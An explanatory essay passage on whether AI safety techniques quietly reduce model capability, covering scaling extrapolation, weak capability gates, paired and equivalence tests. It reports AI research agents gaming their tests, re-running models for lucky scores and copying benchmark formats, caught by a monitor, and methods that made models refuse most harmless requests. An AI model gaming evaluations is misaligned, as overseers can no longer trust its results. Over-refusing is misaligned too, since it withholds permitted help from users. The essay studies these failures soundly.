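These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the largest figures depend on the exact slope of the LSTM's curve. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted data on published models and found that changes in such slopes had contributed very little to progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown. That seems too strong a claim for an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude.

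Small experiments have also produced poor guidance in the past. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced errors in the rule partly to the small models behind it. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule was about as efficient as a later rule. At the 2023 budget, it would require an estimated 3.7 times as much computation as the later rule.

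A safety technique could cause the same kind of divergence. Suppose the control run's reducible loss falls as A × C^(−b), and the treated run's as A′ × C^(−b′). Setting the losses equal, as in the earlier derivation, gives a slowdown that depends on computation:

S = (A′/A)^(1/b′) × C^(b/b′ − 1)

If b is 0.05 and b′ is only 1% smaller, a slowdown of 1.02 for a 1-billion-parameter model becomes 1.12 for a 100-billion-parameter model. If b′ is 5% smaller, the slowdown becomes 1.66. The 1% difference would be hard to see in small runs, because over a hundredfold range of computation it changes the ratio of the two losses by only 0.23%, about as much as changing the random seed might.

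### Fitting the side effect against computation

To estimate a trend, the developer runs both arms at four or more model sizes, increasing the token count in proportion to the parameter count, and fits a line to the difference in scores between the arms against the logarithm of computation. In this invented example, x is the base-10 logarithm of computation relative to the 1-billion-parameter run, and each difference uses scores averaged over three seeds per arm.

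| Parameters | x | Treated minus control |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | −3 | −0.3 |
| 100 million | −2 | −0.8 |
| 320 million | −1 | −0.4 |
| 1 billion | 0 | −0.9 |

The least-squares line is

difference = −0.81 − 0.14x

Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 at every size. Each difference then has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/3) = 0.41, and the 95% margin on the line is

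2.12 × 0.41 × √(1/4 + (x + 1.5)²/5)

The 4 is the number of sizes, −1.5 is the average of their x values, and 5 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The multiplier is 2.12 because the estimate of seed variation comes from the same 24 runs. The margin is wider for model sizes further from the middle of the data.

| Parameters | x | Estimated side effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
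| 1 billion | 0 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.1 |
| 10 billion | 2 | −1.1 | −2.5 to +0.3 |
| 100 billion | 4 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |

The small loss at 1 billion parameters is statistically significant, but at 100 billion the same data are compatible with either a loss of 3.5 points or a gain of 0.8 points.

A researcher who assumes that size makes no difference would average the four results and report −0.6 ± 0.4 for every model. That interval is much narrower only because of the assumption. The fitted slope is −0.14 ± 0.39, so the data can't show whether the assumption is right.

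Increasing the number of seeds to twelve per arm at each size would shrink the margin at 100 billion parameters from ±2.2 to about ±1.0, and the extra runs would take as much computation as 20 runs of the 1-billion-parameter model. Adding one pair of runs at 10 billion parameters would take as much computation as 200 runs of the 1-billion-parameter model and reduce the margin only to ±1.6.

But the larger pair can show whether the line bends, which extra small runs can't. All these intervals assume a straight line, and a technique that hurts small models and helps large ones, as RLHF did in 2022, may not follow one. The developer can check this by writing down the predicted interval for the 10-billion-parameter pair before training it. If the result falls outside that interval, the developer should not trust the prediction for 100 billion parameters either.

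### The case for small experiments, and its limits

Small experiments are the only practical way to repeat a comparison many times. Training one pair of 100-billion-parameter models takes as much computation as training 10,000 pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, and with only one large pair, researchers can't tell a small side effect from seed noise. There is also good evidence that changes in data affect small and large models similarly.

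In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses. Models with 57 million parameters generally predicted which datasets would help or hurt a 760-million-parameter model, though they used 175 times less computation. Small models could be useful predictors even when their accuracy on a test was no better than guessing, because their loss still changed with the training data. Small and large models agreed less on SQuAD and TriviaQA, where the smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, predicted poorly.

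*DataDecide* (2025) made a similar comparison with 25 datasets and three seeds. The ranking of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Scoring the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation.

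However, picking the better of two datasets is easier than measuring a side effect. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the mistakes probably occur mostly when the datasets are nearly equal. Models trained with and without a safety filter are usually nearly equal, since they share most of their data. The target models in both studies were also small, with at most 1 billion parameters.

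Predictions have worked across larger differences in scale when the training recipe stayed the same. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less computation. They also cite several studies in which such predictions failed once the composition of the training data changed, and a filter changes that composition. Experiments on small models also can't reveal a side effect on an ability that only large models have, such as completing long tasks with tools.

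Small experiments are useful for finding large losses in capability and discarding bad versions of a technique. To measure a side effect of a point or two, the developer still needs at least one comparison using models near the size of the final one.

### What developers have disclosed

In 2025 and 2026, no developer appears to have published a comparison of a production model trained with and without a safety technique, though some have published related results.

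Anthropic pretrained models with and without a filter for harmful information and described the results on its Alignment Science Blog. At what the company calls a medium model size, the filter lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly. The company does not identify the model as one of its products.

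Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one production model. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) also released the previous model in two configurations. Comparing the scores of such a pair can show how the additional safeguards affect capability, but not how safety training affected it, because both come from the same trained model.

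Other disclosures are less specific. When Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with weapons, it described the extra computation they needed as moderate. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it used data filtering and substantial post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but listing the methods doesn't show the effect of each one.

OpenAI's midtraining study is closer to a production comparison, but it left out the usual safety training, so the side effect could differ in the company's full pipeline.

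## Why a null result on a few benchmarks is weak evidence

Papers on safety techniques often report that capability scores did not drop significantly, and many readers conclude that the technique does no harm worth worrying about. Statisticians call a comparison that finds no significant difference a null result. Getting from a null result to "no harm" takes an argument with three premises:

1. The tests found no significant difference between the models with and without the technique.
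2. If the technique had caused a loss that matters in something the tests measure, they would have found it.
3. The tests measure everything in which a loss would matter.

If all three are true, the technique caused no loss that matters. But a table of benchmark scores supports only the claim about significance, and even that claim can depend on a lenient rule.

### A capability gate that ten methods passed

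Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to make small language models safer. The agents worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and deception. For each problem, they proposed training methods to raise an open model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks, then trained the model, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes with each method.

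A method that badly damages a model's abilities could still score well on safety, so every method also had to pass a capability check. The check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a length limit. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these benchmarks was entirely below the untrained model's.

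The best methods for all ten problems passed, and the paper concludes that they preserve general capabilities. But an appendix shows that IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight methods and GSM8K scores for seven, though one method lost 10 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues explain that a loss had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail the gate, so passing it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

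### Where the 11 to 13 points come from

For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% interval extends above and below the score by about

h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends 5.5 points either side of a score of 80% and 6.5 points either side of a score of 68%, so the two intervals just touch at 74.5%. If a model fails only when its intervals before and after the technique don't overlap, a model that starts at 80% must lose more than 12 points to fail.

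| Untrained model's score | Loss needed to fail, with 200 questions |
|---|---|
| 70% | 13.2 points |
| 80% | 12.0 points |
| 85% | 11.0 points |

The study's claim of no significant difference depends on its requirement that the intervals not overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Under this rule, a difference must exceed the sum of the two margins, 5.5 + 6.5 = 12 points. But independent errors partly cancel, so the margin on the difference is only √(5.5² + 6.5²) = 8.5 points. If the untrained models scored around 80%, an ordinary test would have found all five of the larger falls significant.

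### Comparing the answers item by item

Both models answered the same questions, which allows a much more sensitive test. Suppose these are the results of two models on 200 IFEval prompts:

| | Treated model right | Treated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model right | 130 | 30 |
| Untrained model wrong | 10 | 30 |

The untrained model scores 80% and the treated model 70%. Their intervals, 74.5% to 85.5% and 63.6% to 76.4%, overlap, so the treated model passes the gate.

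The models agree on 160 prompts, so these don't affect the difference between their scores. They disagree on the other 40 (20%), where exactly one model is right. If the technique had no effect on accuracy, either model would be equally likely to be right on each of these 40 prompts. The chance of the untrained model being right on at least 30 of them would then be about 0.001.

This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend it for checking whether changes meant to make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. In one case, they stored part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at lower numerical precision. Its accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points. A comparison that treated the two scores as independent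 could not distinguish this from noise. But the change had turned 1,241 right answers wrong and only 1,042 wrong answers right, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.000017. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.)

The paired test is more sensitive because its standard error depends on how often the models disagree rather than on how hard the questions are. For n questions, a disagreement rate d and a small difference in accuracy, the standard error is about √(d/n). With d = 20% and n = 200, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points.

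Chen and colleagues do not report disagreement rates. Kübler and colleagues found that lower-precision versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model disagreed with the original on 8.5% to 15% of IFEval prompts. Training probably changes more answers than lowering precision does, so 20% is a reasonable guess for the disagreement rate. The next table uses that rate to estimate the power of both tests, which is the probability of detecting a loss of a given size if it exists. The untrained model again scores 80%, and the paired test has a 5% false-alarm rate.

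| True loss | Chance that the gate finds it | Chance that a paired test finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Under 1% | 16% |
| 5 points | 1% | 47% |
| 10 points | 26% | 94% |
| 15 points | 84% | Over 99% |

A method that reduces instruction following by 10 points would pass the gate about three times in four. The paired test uses the same answers and would catch most such methods, but it would still miss most losses of 2 points, which take more prompts to detect.

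A lenient gate is defensible here because the agents submitted hundreds of methods, and a strict rule would have rejected many harmless ones by chance. The gate also ran in minutes on one GPU. It filters out badly damaged models, but passing it doesn't show that a model is undamaged.

### Ten falls out of ten

Small losses that no single comparison can detect may still show up as a pattern. If the ten methods had no effect on IFEval and chance alone moved the scores, each score would be equally likely to rise or fall (leaving ties aside). The probability of ten falls would be

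(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

This is a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change. Counting ten rises as equally surprising doubles the figure to 0.2%.

The calculation assumes that the ten results are independent, but the ten methods share only five base models. Three started from Qwen3.5-2B, two each from Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Olmo-3-7B, and one from Gemma-2-2B. A lucky baseline score for Qwen3.5-2B would make all three methods built on it look worse. Counting each base model once gives (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. Even that may be too low, because all ten comparisons used the same 200 prompts, and fine-tuning might hurt performance on those prompts more than on most others.

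The falls are large enough to offset much of this uncertainty. The five largest occurred on four different base models, and each would be significant by itself at a 20% disagreement rate. These methods therefore very likely reduced the models' ability to follow instructions. Without placebo runs, however, the results don't show how much of the loss came from the safety content.

### Showing that a difference is small

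A paired test can still miss a loss in capability, so failing to find one does not show that two models are equally capable. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference that would still count as no meaningful change, and the data must then rule out any larger difference.

The usual way to show equivalence is with two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 2 points, one test is for a loss of 2 points or more and the other is for a gain of 2 points or more. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the developer can declare the models equivalent within 2 points. In practice, the developer checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

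Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. The examples below are invented.

| Questions | Disagreement rate | Difference | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | −1.0 | −6.2 to +4.2 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 12% | −3.0 | −4.3 to −1.7 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 12% | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
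| 20,000 | 12% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The results with 200 and 5,000 questions are both null. With 5,000, the developer can rule out a loss of more than about a point. With 200, the developer learns almost nothing, because the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point loss to a 4-point gain.

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how the harness changes a model's safety scores, uses a margin of 2 points because its researchers consider that the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only 4 of 12 comparisons were equivalent by that standard. One harness had an overall effect that was both statistically significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, uses a margin of 10 points. All 12 models in its equivalence analysis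 passed, although McNemar's test found differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages for four of them. Some of those models would fail with a margin of 2 points.

Researchers can still calculate the smallest margin at which the models would count as equivalent after seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results, but calls these margins exclusion bounds instead of claiming equivalence, because nobody chose them in advance as the smallest difference that matters. If a paper reports no significant loss but its data rule out only losses above 8 points, a loss of 7 is still possible, and the reader can decide whether that would be acceptable.

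### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed for an equivalence test follows from the standard error. To allow for a 5% error rate and for random variation in the result, the margin m should be at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Setting m = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(d/n) and solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)² × d

With a disagreement rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points,

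n = (2.487/0.02)² × 0.12 ≈ 1,855 questions

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) uses this formula and says it gives 80% power if the true difference is zero. That is right for a test that only has to rule out a loss. Ruling out both a loss and a gain with 80% power requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the required number of questions from 1,855 to about 2,570. With 1,855 questions, two equally capable models would pass the two-sided test only about 60% of the time.

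The number of questions needed also grows quickly if the technique lowers the score slightly. If the true loss is 1 point, it is only 1 point below the 2-point margin, and a developer needs about 7,420 questions to show that the loss is within that margin.

IFEval has 541 prompts, but a one-sided test with a 2-point margin would need about 3,100 at a 20% disagreement rate. The 200 prompts that Chen and colleagues used could support a margin of about 8 points at best, and the full set about 5. A developer who wants more precision has to write new prompts or use other tests of the same ability.

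### What an audit of compression claims found

Singh examined how often published claims of equivalence meet this standard in research on compression, which makes a model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it, usually by storing its weights at lower precision. Like developers of safety techniques, developers of compression methods need to show that a changed model is about as good as the original.

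The audit covered 16 claims from research papers, descriptions of released models and software documentation. One was that a compressed model showed "negligible" loss. None of the 16 had an equivalence margin set in advance. None was published with the answers to individual questions on the tasks behind the claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Five came with too little information for Singh to judge whether enough questions had been used.

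Of the other 11 papers, 10 used enough questions for a 2-point margin, assuming disagreement rates typical of similar models. The remaining paper used 1,838 questions where Singh's calculation required 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if the disagreement rate were slightly lower. So most of the claims Singh could assess came from papers that used enough questions but did not state a margin or publish the data that a paired test needs. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false.

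Nobody appears to have done a comparable audit of safety papers, so evaluations of safety techniques may be better or worse. In one example, the capability gate in the automated researchers study used far too few questions for a 2-point margin.

### Averages that hide changes

An average can completely hide a loss on one benchmark if scores on others rise. If a technique lowers IFEval by 10 points but raises MMLU by 4 and GSM8K by 6, the average change is zero.

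Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results of several benchmarks. The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark and works best when every ability drops a little. The max-drop test uses the benchmark with the most significant loss and corrects for having picked it out of several. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and lies between the other two.

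One lightly compressed Llama model lost only 0.11 points over six benchmarks, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, however, 17 right answers became wrong and only 4 wrong answers became right. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. This could still be a false alarm, since the model was one of many tested, but the pooled score alone would have given no reason to look further.

Losses and gains can also cancel within a single benchmark. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases, each covering one pair of models on one task. In 145 cases the two scores were identical, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and as many changed from wrong to right.

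Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains on some questions don't cancel losses on others for the user. A model that forgets one American president hasn't made up for it by learning another. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after ordinary post-training, counting how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Training a base model to follow instructions or reason tended to improve mathematics, while losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge. The study didn't test safety techniques, but if one had the same effects, a benchmark suite made up mostly of mathematics could miss the losses.

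A high disagreement rate is not proof of harm, however. On multiple-choice questions, some answers change because the model is guessing. If two models both score 60% on questions with four options, and each guesses afresh whenever it doesn't know the answer, the formula of Harmon and colleagues gives

(0.4/3) × 0.4 = 5.3%

of answers changing from right to wrong by luck, and as many changing back. The models would disagree on nearly 11% of questions without any change in knowledge. Running the same model on different hardware can also change answers. When Kübler and colleagues tried this, 2.7% of results changed, and on IFEval 6.3% did. Another compressed model disagreed with its original on 8.7% of questions and was no less accurate.

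A developer should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction, preferably for each subject, and compare the disagreement rate with the rate between two runs of the control model.

### Selecting methods on the tests that judge them

Each of the ten reported methods was among the best of roughly 150 scored for its problem, and the agents could only win with a method that passed the gate. Selecting methods this way makes the measured capability losses smaller than the true losses.

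Suppose 150 methods all reduce IFEval scores by 14 points, and random variation gives each measurement a standard error of 3 points. If the gate rejects measured losses above 12 points, about 38 of the methods will pass by luck. Their measured losses will average about 10 points, although each method's true loss is 14. Retesting them on the same 200 prompts would not fully correct this, because part of the error comes from which prompts were sampled. The developer needs prompts that were not used to select the methods.

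Chen and colleagues note that their safety scores have the same bias, because the best of many noisy results is too high. They therefore tested the chosen methods with separate safety audits, but they don't report a separate capability test for the ten methods.

In a larger experiment, agents trained a 72-billion-parameter model against ten safety measures, with an extra gate that limited refusals of harmless requests. The confidence interval for the winning method's refusal score started at 1.004, and the method would have failed if the interval had started above 1.005. The researchers acknowledge that this result is noisy. Every rejected method with a higher safety score had failed the same gate, so the search had ended close to the gate's limit.

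Selection also changes what the methods do. The agents knew that a method had to preserve capability, and 63% of all the methods they proposed included something to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The winning method for deception also trained the model on formatting instructions that a program could check, an idea it took from IFEval. This is a sensible way to protect instruction following, but it makes IFEval a less useful guide to abilities that the method did not protect. (That method's IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points.)

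Agents may also try to exploit the tests directly. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in 10 it created training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of these methods was among the ten reported, but human researchers under pressure to publish can do the same things less visibly.

### Abilities the suite does not cover

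More questions cannot reveal a loss in an ability that none of them tests. Chen and colleagues say that their gate covers only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so their methods may have harmed other abilities. Such a loss can be large, as when a defence against prompt injection left a model's MMLU score almost unchanged but destroyed its ability to complete agentic tasks.

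The study also gives direct evidence that a result on one test may not predict the result on another that seems closely related. When the researchers scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same problem, and on a third it made the model worse (−12%). Stable scores on three capability tests are therefore weak evidence that untested abilities are also unchanged.

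In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, the researchers measured how often the model answered harmless requests. Some methods reduced this rate to 6%, far below the required minimum of 58%. The MMLU test could not have revealed this because the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model never had to write a reply.

A safety technique can damage a specific capability without changing the rest, so a few broad tests are a good guide only to broad damage, such as the effect of a learning rate that is far too high. Broad tests can stand in for many others when comparing models of different sizes, because capabilities largely rise and fall together across those models.

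### How much a null result should change a belief

Bayes' rule combines power and coverage into a single number. Suppose a developer initially believes there is a 50% chance that a technique causes a loss that matters. The tests cover one fifth of the abilities where the loss could be. They have an 80% chance of finding a loss that they cover, and otherwise give a false alarm 5% of the time. If there is a loss, the chance of a significant result is

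0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

so the overall power is 20%. The tests then find nothing. The probability of a null result is 80% if the loss exists and 95% if it doesn't, so the developer's new belief in a loss should be

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.457, or about 46%

The null result has moved the developer only from 50% to 46%. The same calculation for other levels of power shows what a better evaluation would be worth:

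| Overall power | Belief in a loss after a null result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

The starting belief matters too. A developer who initially thinks a loss is 10% likely will still think it is about 9% likely after a null result from the test with 20% power. They may be right to ship the technique, but their justification comes almost entirely from what they already knew, such as how the technique works or how similar techniques behaved, and not from the benchmarks.

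### Do many null results add up?

The evidence on a safety technique rarely comes from one evaluation, and under the right conditions, null results from many weak studies can combine into strong evidence. Suppose ten teams each run a study with 20% power, and each study independently covers a different fifth of the abilities. If none finds a significant loss, the developer's belief that the technique reduces capability should fall from 50% to about 15%.

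But research teams tend to use the same popular benchmarks. If all ten studies test the same fifth of the abilities, they soon rule out a loss there and then have nothing more to add. The developer's belief falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.444, or about 44%

Nine more studies have lowered it from 46% to 44%. One test of a previously unmeasured ability would have been more useful.

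Combining estimates is also better than counting null results. If ten independent studies of the same effect each measure a loss of 1 point with a margin of ±2, each is a null result, but their average is a loss of 1 point with a margin of ±0.6, which is clear evidence of a small loss. The ten IFEval results are similar. They come from ten methods that passed the gate, but together they point strongly to a loss.

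Small losses can accumulate across techniques as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its bounds on single comparisons don't limit the slow build-up of smaller effects through repeated stages of a pipeline. If a developer adds five safety techniques and shows that each lowers the score by less than 2 points, the five together could still lower it by nearly 10, or by more if they worsen each other's losses. The developer therefore needs an equivalence test of the whole pipeline too.

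### What a strong null result looks like

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) is a good example, from another field, of how to support a null result. Ferrara tested whether eight open models could tell when an experimenter had altered their internal computation, and they did no better than chance. An equivalence test showed that any advantage over chance was smaller than 0.15 percentage points on the study's measure. Ferrara also ran a positive control, a case in which the test should find an effect, using a model fine-tuned to detect such alterations. In the same test, that model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the other models' null result can't be due to a test that was unable to detect anything.

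A capability evaluation can use the same approach. The developer could weaken a copy of the control model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision, until a very large test shows it has lost about 2 points. If the planned evaluation can't distinguish this copy from the original, it couldn't detect a 2-point loss from the safety technique either. Weakening only one ability, such as tool use, would test whether the evaluation covers that ability.

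A convincing follow-up to the automated researchers study would take a moderate amount of computation. Screening about 1,500 methods on 200 IFEval prompts each took around 300,000 responses. Testing only the ten winners and their five base models on 3,100 new prompts would take 46,500 responses, less than a sixth as many. The researchers could keep the lenient gate for the search and apply a strict test to the methods they report. They would also need new tests for knowledge and mathematics, and for abilities that the gate left out.

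The follow-up would set a margin for each ability before anyone saw the results and report how many answers changed in each direction. It would repeat the training with several seeds, since a paired test on one pair of models measures the difference between those two models, not the technique's average effect. It would also test the models again after further fine-tuning. Publishing the models' answers to each question would let other researchers check the calculation or apply a stricter margin.

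A strong null result might then read: "We trained three models with the technique and three without it, and declared a margin of 2 points for each ability. On 3,100 new instruction-following prompts, the difference was −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to +1.3. The same test detected a copy we weakened by 2 points. Results for knowledge, mathematics, harmless requests and agentic tasks also fell within their margins, before and after further fine-tuning."
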